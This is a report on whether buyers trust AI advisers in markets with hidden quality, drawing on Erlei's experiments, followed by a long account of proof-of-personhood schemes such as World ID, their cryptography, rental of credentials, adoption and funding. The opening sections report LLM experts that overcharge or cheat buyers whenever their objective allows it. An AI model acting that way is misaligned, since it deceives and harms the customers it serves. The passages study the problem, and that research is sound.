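| Maximise the two payoffs combined | Mostly honest | Honest | Overcharges |

The odd result in the last cell follows from the AI expert's objective. Overcharging moves points from the buyer to the expert and leaves the total unchanged, so an AI that maximizes only the total has no reason to avoid it. The AI buyers in these simulations could not see the objective. Without liability, none of them ever approached an expert, even an honest one, but with liability all of them did.

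Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. In some games the AI was instructed to maximise the expert's payoff, and in others the expert chose its objective. Another 610 people played buyers. When buyers could see the expert's choice of objective, 80% of them entered the market with no rules, compared with 66% when the choice was hidden. The share of experts who picked a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11% when the choice was visible, and the share who picked one that maximised the expert's and buyer's combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Experts who kept the decisions themselves also lost buyers. When every AI was self-interested and buyers knew it, participation fell from 70% to 56%, and more of the remaining buyers chose a human.

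So buyers cared much more about the expert's objective than about whether the expert was human. A preference for people in this market looks like a belief that people cheat less, and better information about the AI could remove that preference. But Erlei controlled the prompts, so the stated objective was always true. Online, a company that gives its AI self-interested instructions can write "our AI puts you first" as easily as an honest company can, so somebody would have to inspect the instructions.

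Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the simulations with the newer GPT-5.1 on both sides. Experts given no objective or a self-interested one again meant to cheat whenever they could. A fair or combined-payoff objective nearly ended the cheating, but experts with the combined-payoff objective priced so low that they lost money. With liability, every buyer again entered the market.

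Over 16 rounds, almost all the AI buyers learned to enter the market as prices fell, but the self-interested experts kept cheating. Letting buyers recognise an expert from earlier rounds did not reliably help. With self-interested experts, each group of buyers earned $55 when it could identify them and $160 when it couldn't; it would have earned $102 by staying out throughout. With experts that had no stated objective, each group earned $184 when it could identify them and $103 when it couldn't. Reputation disciplines sellers only if buyers leave those who cheated them, and these buyers mostly looked at the price.

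### Who pays when the advice is wrong

These experiments suggest that people pay human experts partly for a guarantee. McGurk and Khachaturov expect lawyers, doctors and engineers to keep a premium because they are accountable for mistakes in ways that AI currently is not. In Erlei's game, the AI's owner was as accountable as a human expert, and buyers treated the AI and the human expert alike. If a company accepts liability for its AI's advice, the premium for a human adviser could shrink to whatever the law requires or to what clients will pay for the conversation. The game involved nothing like therapy or handmade pottery, so it has little bearing on the other two reasons for wanting a person.

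The game also enforced liability perfectly, so the expert had to fix the problem at once, without a lawsuit. Erlei and Meub note that in real markets buyers often cannot prove fraud or negligence because they lack the knowledge to recognise it. A guarantee works best where the failure is visible, as when a tax authority sends a bill. A tax service that promised to pay its clients' fines would offer much of what brought Erlei's buyers back, whether a person or software filled in the return. Clients would need to know the company's name and that it had the money to pay, and checking that a human was at the keyboard would not establish either.

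## How does proof of personhood work, and what can it not prove?

A proof of personhood is a credential that gives some assurance that each account belongs to a different living person, without revealing who that person is. It defends against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many people by running many accounts. Such a credential is often enough for a review site or a ticket seller, but a client who might sue an adviser needs to know the adviser's name.

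The largest scheme is World ID, with about 18 million holders. Its developer is Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Many documents about World ID still use the project's old name, Worldcoin.

### From an eye to an entry on a list

Enrolment begins on the person's phone, where an app creates a secret number and calculates a second number from it, called the identity commitment. The commitment can be public because nobody can work out the secret from it.

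The person then goes to an Orb, a spherical device that photographs the eyes and face. Neural networks inside the Orb look for fraud, such as a picture held up to the camera. Software turns the pattern of the iris into an iris code, which is a string of 12,800 digits according to *The Orb's Eye*, by Annett, Keagle and Giordano. World's head of World ID explains the reasons for this design in Dock's *Inside World ID*. Irises contain a lot of distinguishing detail, and people don't leave copies of them everywhere, as they do with fingerprints. A purpose-built camera can also sign its results, which makes it harder to feed in pictures from elsewhere.

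A central service compares the new iris code with every code it already holds. Two scans of the same eye always differ slightly, so the service measures the distance between the codes. If the distance falls below a threshold, it rejects the newcomer as a duplicate, according to *Privacy Deep Dive*, a post from the project. Otherwise it checks that a genuine Orb signed the code and adds the identity commitment to a public list. Each entry on the list should then stand for a different person.

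### Proving membership without pointing to an entry

When a website asks for a World ID, the phone has to show that it holds the secret behind some entry on the list. If it showed the entry itself, every site would see the same number and the sites could match their records. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Worldcoin's *Zero-knowledge proofs* gives the example of proving that you are over 18 without giving your date of birth.

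It is possible to prove that you know a secret without revealing it. Suppose a ring-shaped corridor has one entrance and a locked door at the far side, and Anna says she has the key. She walks in while Ben waits outside, where he can't see whether she goes left or right. He then calls out which side she must come back from. With the key she can always do it, but without it she will be on the wrong side half the time. After 20 rounds, someone without the key has only about a one-in-a-million chance of having passed every time, and Ben still hasn't seen the key. World ID uses mathematics instead of a corridor, and a single message instead of repeated rounds. The phone calculates the message and the site checks it.

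The site must also recognise someone who tries to open a second account. The phone therefore calculates a code, called a nullifier, from the person's secret, the site's identifier and the action, such as opening an account. The same inputs always give the same code, so a second attempt produces a code the site has already stored. On another site the code is different, and two sites that compare their stored codes can't tell that they share a customer.

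World released World ID 4.0 in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that this version ties the credential to an account instead of a single phone and makes each code usable only once. The code must still be the same when one person tries to open two accounts, or the limit of one account per person would fail.

On the freelance site, the operator with forty profiles could register only one under his own World ID, and a ban on it would last. A phone check can't do that because he can buy a new number for 29 cents.

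### What a good credential has to do

In 2024, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, in *Personhood credentials*, set out what any such scheme needs. They built their case on two things that AI could not do, which were to pass as a person offline and to break modern cryptography. Both are assumptions that need rechecking as AI improves. The paper has two requirements:

- **Credential limits.** An issuer gives each person at most one credential and checks for duplicates at enrolment. Credentials expire, or the issuer checks the holder again from time to time, so that stolen and sold ones stop working.
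- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** The issuer stores as little about people as it can. A site learns only that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if it needs to know, that they haven't used it there before. Nobody can connect a person's activity on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

These requirements conflict because an issuer that keeps no records can't tell which credential to cancel when someone loses a phone, while one that keeps full records could trace its users. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a simpler solution for some issuers.

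They also want several issuers, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. But if a site accepts five issuers, one person can open five accounts, and the operator needs eight people instead of forty for forty profiles.

An older version of Worldcoin's white paper, *World ID*, says that a credential lasts forever unless someone revokes it, and leaves open whether to add an expiry date. It also acknowledges that people who lose access can get a new World ID from an Orb, but that this may reset the codes that sites have stored. A banned seller could then return under a new, easily obtained pseudonym, which the scheme is meant to prevent. The fourth version reworked account recovery, so this may have changed.

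### Three tiers and four rivals

World ID comes in three tiers, and each company that uses it chooses which to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that World ranks a selfie as the low tier, an official identity document as medium and an Orb scan as high.

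A selfie is the cheapest check to require and the easiest to fake, because AI can generate a convincing face. Some passports and national identity cards contain a chip with signed data, which a forger can't alter without breaking the signature. Checks of American driving licences, however, often rely on a photo of the card, which AI can also generate.

The ranking comes from World, which makes the Orb. Worldcoin argues that only iris scans can establish uniqueness worldwide. It is right about documents, since about 850 million people have no official identification. But a shop whose customers all live in one country with reliable identity cards might do nearly as well with a document check.

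Worldcoin's *Proof of Personhood*, a guide for developers, recommends using the weakest check that would cost a cheater more to get around than they would gain. A phone number is enough to protect something worth a few cents, but not a $250 promotion.

| Method | What limits people to one credential | How a cheat gets more | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orb scan | Comparison with every earlier iris code | Pays other people to enrol | People with no Orb nearby, or who refuse a scan |
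| Government identity wallet | One official document each | Uses documents from several countries, or other people's | People without papers |
| Device attestation | Nothing, because it counts devices | Buys more devices | People with old or unusual devices |
| Social vouching | Existing members vouch for newcomers | Joins several social circles | People with few connections |
| In-person events | Nobody can be in two places at once | Pays other people to attend | People who can't travel or take time off |

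A government wallet, such as the one the European Union is developing, is a phone app that holds official documents in digital form. It isn't automatically anonymous. Estonia's identity card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online but doesn't hide which citizen is signing. British Columbia already issues something closer to a personhood credential. *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* (2025), from W3C, the web's main standards body, warns that the risk of abuse is higher when legal names are involved.

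In device attestation, a chip in a phone or security key signs a statement that the device is genuine. This proves that the device is real, but one person can buy many devices. Forty used phones at $50 each would cost the freelance operator $2,000, and they would work on every site that accepts device attestation. Adler and colleagues conclude that hardware identifiers aren't scarce enough to show that two holders are different people.

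Vouching schemes depend on members' judgement of one another. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews such schemes as an alternative to trusting a central authority. Vouching is good at showing that a person exists but worse at showing that they haven't already joined through other friends.

In-person events solve that problem by having everyone attend at the same time. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) proposes "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends gets one digital token without having to show a name. The tokens have to expire quickly, so everyone must keep attending.

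### What a valid credential leaves open

A valid World ID from the Orb tier shows a site that an Orb once scanned a person and found no earlier match. It doesn't show whether that person is holding the phone now, gave the proof freely or means to deal honestly. A cryptographic framework by Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) is designed to prove that someone is a "real, unique, and reputable human", of which World ID covers the first two qualities.

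Some people also won't get a credential that they are entitled to. The Orb system compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so the risk of a false match grows with the scheme. If f is the chance that two strangers' codes fall within the threshold and N is the number already enrolled, the chance of a mistaken rejection is about

N × f

Suppose f, the chance that the system wrongly matches two different people, is one in a trillion. After 18 million enrolments, the next new person has about a 1 in 55,000 chance of being rejected by mistake. After a billion, the chance is 1 in 1,000, and the service would have wrongly rejected about half a million people. Requiring a closer match before rejecting anyone would reduce these mistakes, but it would let more people enrol twice. A rejected person may find it hard to appeal, because the system deliberately keeps no names that could show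 the match was false.

A proof also can't show whether someone was coerced. Worldcoin's own list of threats includes people who manipulate others into verifying or take over their phones. Victims can get a new World ID from an Orb if they find out what happened. The same list includes "identity sale", in which holders choose to sell their World IDs.

### How Idena's members became employees

The best evidence on bought and rented credentials comes from Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019 that paid every verified person in its own currency. Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same hour and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. AI models of that time couldn't solve the puzzles, and hardly anyone was quick enough to do two sets in that time.

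Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up 20% of each account's earnings, and anyone who knew the account's secret key could withdraw them. A seller would still know the key after the sale, so they could take the buyer's money and then withdraw the locked earnings too.

Operators paid people wages to solve Idena's puzzles, but kept the account keys and collected the rewards themselves. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) traced this through payment records, with inside help from Nikulin, who founded Idena. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The share of accounts run by individuals fell from 62% to 27% in under a year.

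Pay explains why, since an account earned roughly $2 to $14 for a session of at most half an hour. At the paper's estimated median wages, half an hour of work cost 36 cents in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia, so an operator could match the local wage and keep most of the reward. Big operators also had lower costs, because after a rule change in March 2021 one computer could serve all their accounts, while an individual still had to run their own.

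Simultaneous transfers from hundreds of accounts to one wallet show that somebody else held the keys, but some members may have willingly handed over the chores. Ohlhaver and colleagues think most members weren't making an informed choice, and two operators, who together had about 14% of accounts, said they paid people to attend. The 40% figure may well be too low, because it leaves out 84 medium-sized groups with another fifth of the accounts.

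Idena paid people just for having an account, which most websites don't do. But a fake account that can sell covers or reviews also earns money, which can pay a lender just as well.

### The price of borrowing a person

An operator doesn't care what the average holder would charge, only what the cheapest ones would. A holder should be willing to lend for any price above

wt + L

where w is the holder's hourly wage, t the hours it takes and L whatever the holder expects to lose by lending. If an account earns the operator more than the lowest such price, the check won't keep the operator out.

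The barrier a credential creates is no higher than the lowest price at which someone will lend it, however good the Orb's cameras are. Suppose a scheme has ten million holders, and one in a thousand would lend their credential for $5, while the rest would refuse any offer below $200. That leaves 10,000 credentials available at $5 each. The freelance operator would pay $200 for forty of them, far more than the $12 for phone numbers, but would recover that by selling two covers at $120 each.

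L is lowest for people who don't use the site, because they lose nothing if they are banned. Privacy lowers L further. Sites can't connect a person's codes, so a lender banned from the freelance site keeps a clean record on every other site. And w is lowest where wages are lowest, so the world's poorest holders set the rental price in a scheme open to everyone. A credential limited to residents of a rich country would cost more to rent, much as Japanese phone numbers cost more than Russian ones, but it would exclude the people World ID is most meant to include.

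The credential does make bans expensive for the operator. If the site removes half of the operator's profiles every five weeks, the operator has to recruit 20 new people each time, or about 200 a year, whereas a phone check would require only 20 new numbers each time. The operator may well spend more on finding these people than on paying them.

World IDs have been on sale too. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese websites offered credentials from Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that the price was once $30. Some of that price probably paid for the cryptocurrency that holders receive. If the figure was right, even the strongest credential failed the $250 test in World's own guide, because a cheat could buy one for $30, claim the promotion and make $220.

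The obvious remedy is to check more often. World does this with face authentication, in which the phone compares a new selfie with the picture the Orb took. A buyer who lives far from the seller would fail this check. Worldcoin admits that an app can't fully trust a user's phone or its camera, and the older white paper reserved the check for low-stakes uses. For high-stakes uses, the holder would return to an Orb.

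Neither check stops a willing lender. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where workers pass the check and hand over the account, just as workers now solve website puzzles for a fraction of a cent each. At Indonesia's median wage, a 20-second selfie costs 0.4 cents in labor. Even if every ad view required a selfie, that would be slightly less than the 0.5 cents a view earns at $5 per thousand. Honest readers would not put up with taking a selfie for every ad.

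Idena's regular puzzles did not clearly make cheating more expensive than buying a World ID outright. A $30 World ID that lasts two years costs about 29 cents a week. Paying someone to solve puzzles for half an hour every two weeks costs 18 cents a week at the Indonesian wage and 55 cents at the Russian one.

### When the holder sends an agent

People can lend a credential most easily to their own AI agents. Adler and colleagues point out that a dating site might ban this but would struggle to detect it after sign-up. The credential still limits each person to one agent-run profile.

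World now offers a delegation tool called AgentKit, which lets a verified person attach proof of their humanness to an agent, according to *How World ID's Biggest Upgrade Replaces Device Trust With Human Continuity*. A shop that receives the agent's request can then learn that a unique person is behind it, without learning who. Okta, which sells login systems to companies, worked with Tools for Humanity to develop a similar tool called Human Principal. That tool was about to enter beta testing in April 2026. According to Axios, Okta's work with World is meant to check that a real person approved certain actions taken by an AI system.

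When people can delegate a World ID to an AI agent, the credential is no longer meant to show that a human is present. Probably no one is, and it instead indicates that a human is accountable for what the agent does. Dock reports the view that agents need "accountable delegation" more than proof of human.

The weaker claim is more useful to a shop that needs to tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's bot, because a fraudster running thousands of agents would need thousands of people. Adler and colleagues give the example of an auction in which one buyer submits low offers from several invented bidders to make the seller doubt what the item is worth. If all the agents carry the same person's code, the auction site can see that they are one bidder.

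A site can hold a person accountable only through the penalties it can impose. It can suspend their credential, which stops both the person and their agents from returning. But a personhood credential hides the holder's name, so a buyer cheated out of $500 by an agent has nobody to sue. Adler and colleagues concede this and expect that some uses will need a fuller system that identifies the person. Suspension is enough to discourage spam, but not a $500 theft by someone who values the account at $50, and someone who is paid to lend out their credential and never uses the site has nothing to lose.

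The strength of the proof also depends on what the person approved. A standing permission shows that someone trusted the agent when they granted it, perhaps a month ago, while approval of a single payment is much stronger evidence that they wanted that payment made. But if an agent asks for approval fifty times a day, its owner will learn to tap "yes" without reading.

Agents without a credential may be at a disadvantage even if showing one is optional. Adler and colleagues expect sites to distrust them, just as buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models distrust sellers who don't disclose the quality of their goods. That distrust would extend to agents whose owners have no credential because the nearest Orb is a day's journey away.

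### Privacy objections and the replies

People can't replace a leaked iris scan the way they can replace a leaked password. In Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, World says that the Orb encrypts its pictures of a person's irises, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. World calls this "personal custody" and says that it covers the iris code too.

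That account must be incomplete, because a service that rejects duplicates has to compare newcomers with something. *Privacy Deep Dive* says that a database holds the iris codes of earlier enrolments. It adds that zero-knowledge proofs would protect people even if the database became public, since nobody could link a code to what its owner does online. This is a good answer for online activity, but a weaker one for keeping enrolment itself private, because anyone able to scan a person's eye could presumably look for a match.

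An early critique, Forrester's *The Web Needs A Way Of Proving That You're A Real Person*, said the safeguards amounted to "trust us" because the Orb's hardware and software were proprietary. World has since released the Orb's schematics, and it pays people who find security flaws. Adler and colleagues think that publishing schematics helps but can't prove that a particular device has no back door. Websites also have to trust the issuer. Worldcoin's own threat list includes the risk that the organisations writing the Orb's software might secretly create World IDs, and each extra ID would cost them nothing.

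The credential also doesn't stop sites from identifying people in other ways. A site can still recognise visitors by their browser or email address, or trick them into uploading a passport by falsely claiming that renewing the credential requires one. Governments could order sites to hand over their records, or keep the hardware out of the country to silence dissidents. To reduce these risks, Adler and colleagues propose a choice of issuers and outside audits, and would prefer that basic services not require a credential. They acknowledge that their scheme would still make anonymous posts without a credential easier to dismiss.

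Measures against renting out World IDs also affect privacy. World used to delete the Orb's pictures by default, but now sends them to the user's phone. It does this partly because face authentication, its main defence against the sale of World IDs, needs a picture for comparison.

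## Who has adopted proof of personhood, and who pays for it?

More than 18 million people have looked into one of World's Orbs, partly because World offered them cryptocurrency. Investors have covered the cost so far, and World now wants apps to pay instead. Whether they will depends on how the credential benefits them, and few of World's partners have reported any results.

### Members, scans and uses

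According to Eightco (2026), more than 39 million people had joined World by its third anniversary in July 2026, and more than 18 million of them had been verified by an iris scan at an Orb. The other 21 million or so have accounts but could not use a site that requires Orb verification. Eightco is a listed company that holds about 302 million of World's tokens (WLD), so it gains when World looks successful.

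Press reports often confuse World ID sign-ups with Orb verifications. Axios wrote that 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, but Gizmodo gives nearly the same number for Orb verifications. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported that sign-ups had already passed 26 million a year earlier, with 12.35 million people Orb-verified on 28 April 2025.

Neither number shows how many people use a World ID. Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, said in April 2026 that holders had used their credentials 150 million times, Biometric Update reported. Two months later, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* credited World with 450 million users, which must be a mistake for uses. Eightco's July figure was 475 million. These figures imply 300 million uses in two months, twice as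 many as in the previous three years, and then only 25 million in the next month. A change in what World counts would explain this more easily than a change in members' behavior.

Even 475 million uses amount to only about 26 for each Orb-verified person since 2023. Someone who proved their humanness to one app a day would reach that total within a month. Blockworks' *World's biometric identity ambitions draw $135M in fresh funding* compared World's 12.6 million verified people with the roughly 10 million monthly active users of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The comparison favors World because it counts everyone who ever enrolled in World but only the people who used Coinbase that month.

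In October 2026 World made its app available in more than 150 countries, although the top tier still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Total membership can now grow quickly without new iris scans, so the gap between total members and Orb-verified members will probably widen.

### Enrolment slowed after September 2025

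| Date | People verified at an Orb | Average gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 6 million | |
| April 2025 | 12.35 million | 660,000 |
| September 2025 | 16.9 million | 900,000 |
| April 2026 | 17.9 million | 150,000 |
| July 2026 | More than 18 million | At least 30,000 |

The September figure comes from Eightco (2025), which said that World had added 1.9 million people in the three weeks since Eightco began buying the token. That would be about 90,000 a day, compared with about 5,000 a day over the next six and a half months. Either a burst of enrolment ended abruptly or Eightco started from an out-of-date count.

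World has far fewer users than its founders expected. In 2021 they aimed for a billion by the end of 2023, according to Protos' *Worldcoin misses its 2023 goal of one billion users by 994 million* (2024). Soon after the 2023 launch, when 2 million people had signed up, Altman hoped "for that number to get to 2 billion", The Independent reported. TechSpot, citing Business Insider, put the count at 17.5 million in late 2025, less than 2% of the billion-user goal. At its pace over the following months, World would need more than 500 years to reach a billion. An earlier target was 20 million to 30 million sign-ups by the end of 2022, according to The Block's *Looking back at eyeball-scanner Worldcoin's tumultuous year*. World reached that target more than two years late, and only if accounts without a scan are counted.

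A shortage of Orbs doesn't explain the shortfall. Protos' *World Network is still 988 million sign-ups short* (2025) reports an average of 705,000 enrolments a month between July 2024 and March 2025, while the number of active Orbs tripled to 1,510. That is between 15 and 46 people a day for each Orb. A scan takes seconds, so an Orb open for ten hours a day was idle most of the time. Distance may still deter people, and in April Sada promised enough Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles that most residents would be within ten minutes of one.

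World had verified 17.9 million people by April 2026, but only about 1.1 million of them (6%) were in North America, Axios reports, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. This is partly because World launched in the United States only in the spring of 2025. Still, most of the partners it announced in April are American companies.

### What members were paid

World has so far paid its members to get its credential. According to Blockworks' *World's killer consumer app might be UBI*, members had received an average of about 50 WLD each, worth about $50 at the time and nearly $600 at the token's peak. At the August 2026 price of $0.32, 50 WLD were worth $16.

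Enrolment and the token's value both fell, as they might if people were enrolling for the money. But enrolment may also have fallen because several governments restricted World, and because the most curious people had presumably enrolled first. Comparing daily enrolments with the token's daily price in each country would separate these causes.

The money also affects who joins. In the Idena study, half an hour's work cost 36 cents in Indonesia. At that wage, $50 is about 70 hours' pay, and $16 is 22 hours' pay for one trip to an Orb. In San Francisco, $16 is about the price of lunch. A payment of the same size everywhere therefore attracts people most strongly where wages are lowest, and holders there would also lend out a credential for the least money. By spending its tokens on this growth, World has made its credential less valuable to the apps it now wants to charge.

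World also subsidises members after they enrol. Verified people already get help with transaction fees on World Chain, the project's blockchain. Its developers have proposed giving each holder a budget based on the strength of their credential, so people verified by an Orb scan would get more than those who passed a weaker check.

### Who has paid so far

Blockworks values all the tokens given to members at $1.61 billion, counting each at its price around the time World handed it out. If about 12 million people had received tokens by then, the average was about $134 per person. World created the tokens, so it did not have to raise this money. The cost fell on the people who bought tokens from members and on other holders, whose share of the total shrank.

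World also sells tokens to investors. It raised $135 million that way in 2025 and $65 million in March 2026, when four buyers paid an average of about 27 cents a token, according to Particle.news' *World Foundation Raises $65 Million Through WLD OTC Sales*. That sale came to roughly 239 million tokens, nearly 7% of the circulating supply implied by Eightco's August figures. The money was for operations, research and Orbs.

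In July the World Foundation, the non-profit behind the protocol, raised another $52.5 million by selling WLD tokens. The investment firm Pantera Capital led the purchase, and buyers can't sell their tokens for a year, according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026). The buyers are betting that the token will still be worth something in July 2027. The sale is weaker evidence that anyone will pay to know whether a user is human, since the token's price can rise for other reasons.

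Some of the money also circulates among related companies. The other buyers in July were Bain Capital Crypto, Eightco, Selini Capital and Susquehanna Crypto, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). The World Foundation is one of Eightco's backers, according to an August press release (Eightco, 2026). Eightco also owns a $1 million stake in Mythical Games, which uses World ID against bots. Bain Capital Crypto is an arm of the investment firm Bain Capital, which has backed Tools for Humanity and became a customer in October.

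Bain Capital owns part of the supplier, which gives it a second reason to sign up, so its use of the product is weaker evidence of demand than an unrelated customer's would be. Investors often use the products they invest in, and nothing here is hidden.

These sums are small next to Tools for Humanity's costs. The company had more than 500 employees before it began layoffs on 8 June 2026. If each cost $200,000 a year, the annual payroll alone was about $100 million, nearly twice what the July sale raised. The company itself raised $240 million in late 2024 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to HRKatha (2026), but has struggled to show how the Orb will bring in revenue.

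### Fees for apps

World has always planned to replace token sales with fees. In May 2025 its representatives told a W3C group that details would follow by June, according to the minutes in W3C's *CCG Weekly 2025-05-06* (2025). Under the model World published at its April 2026 launch event, companies would pay to check whether their customers are human, at no charge to the customers. *Prevent Double Human* (signumgc, 2026), an enthusiastic account by people who attended, noted that World had not yet started charging the fees. After the June layoffs, Tools for Humanity centred its new strategy on charging apps.

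The accounts of World's fee model give no price per check, and they differ on what World will charge for. According to signumgc, a company pays for each of its users, while Eightco describes a fee for each verification, shared between the credential's issuer and the protocol. The difference affects security as well as income. An app that pays per user can repeat the check at no extra charge, but one that pays per verification saves money by checking only at sign-up, which is the easiest check for someone with a borrowed credential to pass.

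Fees would have to be high to replace the money from investors. If each of the 475 million uses had earned World ten cents, it would have taken in $47.5 million in three years. That is less than the July sale raised and about 3% of the value of the tokens members received. Nobody may be willing to pay for many of those uses, either.

Eightco repeats World's estimate of a $6.35 trillion "addressable revenue opportunity" in 13 industries, from banking to gaming. That figure can't be a measure of what companies would pay to keep bots out. It comes to about $790 for every person alive, and it is more than 100 times Juniper Research's estimate of worldwide losses to advertising fraud in 2025, which is $56 billion and itself on the high side.

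### What the partners have switched on

World announced many partnerships at once in April 2026, and they were at very different stages. The table combines the latest reports from Axios, Biometric Update, Birchall, Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* (2026) and Nusca's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026).

| Partner | Use of World ID | Latest reported stage |
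|---|---|---|
| Tinder | Optional badge on a profile; age check in Japan | Live worldwide, April 2026 |
| Zoom | Badge beside a person on a video call | Adoption announced, October 2026 |
| VanEck and Bain Capital | Checks on staff, with Orbs in the office | Adoption announced, October 2026; VanEck was testing in April |
| Docusign | Evidence that a person is behind a signature | Test in April 2026, with plans to sell it as a premium feature |
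| Okta | Proof that a person approved an agent's action | About to enter beta testing, April 2026 |
| Shopify | Proof that a person is behind a shopping agent | Test integration, April 2026 |
| Concert tickets | Tickets reserved for Orb-verified people | One sale of 1,000 tickets; a 2027 tour planned |
| Reddit | Not specified | Talks or joint work, June 2026 |
| Amazon Web Services | Tools for businesses | In preparation, April 2026 |

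Of these, only Tinder offers the credential to a mass consumer audience today. The status of several others may have changed since the spring, but testing a feature commits a company to very little. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, has suggested that some proof of humanness may become inevitable, according to Birchall, but that forecast doesn't commit Reddit to World.

### Tinder's badge and five free Boosts

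A Tinder user who has visited an Orb can link their World ID and show a "Verified Human" badge. Tinder also gives that user five free Boosts, each of which makes a profile up to ten times as visible for half an hour.

Tinder gives five Boosts to users who prove that they are human. Together, the Boosts last two and a half hours and bring at most as much exposure as 25 ordinary hours. If a Boost sold for $5, the reward would be worth $25 to someone who would have bought all five anyway, and nothing to someone who wouldn't. It costs Tinder little apart from lost sales to the first group. It mainly disadvantages other users, whose profiles move down the queue when a boosted profile moves up.

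The badge can't do much yet because so few people are verified. North America, excluding Mexico, has roughly 300 million adults, and World has verified about one in 270. Suppose 10% of Tinder profiles are fake and one genuine user in 270 has a badge. Among profiles without a badge, 10.03% are fake. Users learn almost nothing from a missing badge, so the pressure that turns an optional certificate into a requirement hasn't begun. In the advertising example, that pressure became strong once publishers had certified about 60% of human views. Badges might be much more common in Japan, where World has been putting Orbs in 3,000 shops and other retail sites run with its partner Medirom.

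Tinder has reported one result, from Japan, where it uses World to check users' ages. Its chief product officer, Mark Van Ryswyk, said the check now takes two minutes instead of half an hour. That saves honest users time, but measuring authenticity would require comparing fraud reports, replies or matches for badged and unbadged profiles. The five Boosts complicate even that comparison, since a badged profile would get more matches simply because more people see it. Tinder could give Boosts to a random half of badge holders and compare the two halves.

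An age check also has to be accurate near the legal limit. The Orb, which only adults may use, estimates age from the eye, but signumgc's Orb trainer said the estimate is least certain within a couple of years of 18. If Tinder relies on that estimate, its check is least reliable for users just under 18, whom it needs to exclude.

### A thousand concert tickets

Ticketing suits World ID better than dating does, because the seller wants to limit how many tickets each person buys and doesn't care who they are. World's Concert Kit reserves tickets for Orb-verified people. Birchall writes that the musician Anderson .Paak used it for 1,000 tickets and reportedly blocked more than 100,000 bot attempts.

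That is a hundred attempts per ticket, but one program can try thousands of times, so a handful of touts could account for the total. A weaker check might also have stopped them. Fans would care about how many of the 1,000 tickets turned up on resale sites, compared with tickets for a similar concert without the check.

A tout can still pay verified people to buy tickets. If a $100 ticket resells for $300, the tout can pay a stranger $30 to buy it and keep $170. The check slows touts down because they have to recruit people one at a time instead of running a script. Recruiting would still be profitable for a Taylor Swift tour. One presale brought Ticketmaster 3.5 billion requests in a day, and touts resold tickets for up to 70 times face value.

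World has also overstated its support among musicians. In April, Biometric Update reported that tours by Thirty Seconds to Mars and by Bruno Mars and Anderson .Paak would use the tool. Bruno Mars's team later said that nobody had discussed a partnership with them. As of June, Thirty Seconds to Mars still planned to set aside some tickets for its 2027 tour.

### Video calls and office Orbs

The October 2026 announcement concerned two investment firms, VanEck and Bain Capital, which are adopting World ID to keep impostors away from their own business. They will keep Orbs in their offices so that employees can enrol. World has not launched a product for bank customers. On a Zoom call, people who pass World's face authentication get a small blue badge, and a company can reserve the check for sensitive calls.

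At the April launch, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, appeared on screen with the badge, beside a deepfake of Alex Blania, the chief executive of Tools for Humanity. The real Blania then passed the face check from a hospital bed. World argues that its method is more robust than most deepfake detectors, which look for flaws in the picture and so have to keep up with better fakes. The face check relies instead on a phone camera and a photograph taken in person and signed by the Orb.

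Unlike Tinder, an employer can order everyone to enrol. A firm with 200 employees can reach full coverage in a week, and from then on a missing badge is suspicious. World's small membership therefore matters much less in an office than on a dating site.

But an employer mostly needs proof of identity, not proof of personhood. When a caller claims to be the finance director and asks for a transfer, the firm wants to know whether it is really the finance director, and proof of personhood shows only that the caller is a unique human. According to Nusca, the badge is supposed to show that people are who they say they are. That requires somebody, most naturally the employer when it enrols its staff, to tie the World ID to a name. The firm is then buying a face check with a trustworthy reference photo, which is closer to a staff pass than to an anonymous credential. Anonymity, the original selling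 point, has no value in a meeting where everyone is supposed to know who the others are.

### Other routes to the same check

Tinder requires new users to pass a face check, starting in California and expanding from there. Mobile ID World calls this check and the World badge complementary, because the face check compares a live selfie with the profile photos to show that the person matches them, while the badge shows that the person is unique. The badge is optional and requires a trip to an Orb, so for most people on Tinder, the selfie is the check that will affect whom they meet.

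Government schemes could reach more people than World because states already hold the records, but that hasn't guaranteed that people use them. Britain's digital Veteran Card reached 23,000 downloads in its first year, which Biometric Update called a rare, modest success for British digital identity. Australia planned to let private companies apply to use its government identity system from 1 December 2026. The plan's success will depend partly on whether businesses find the system cheaper than checking documents themselves.

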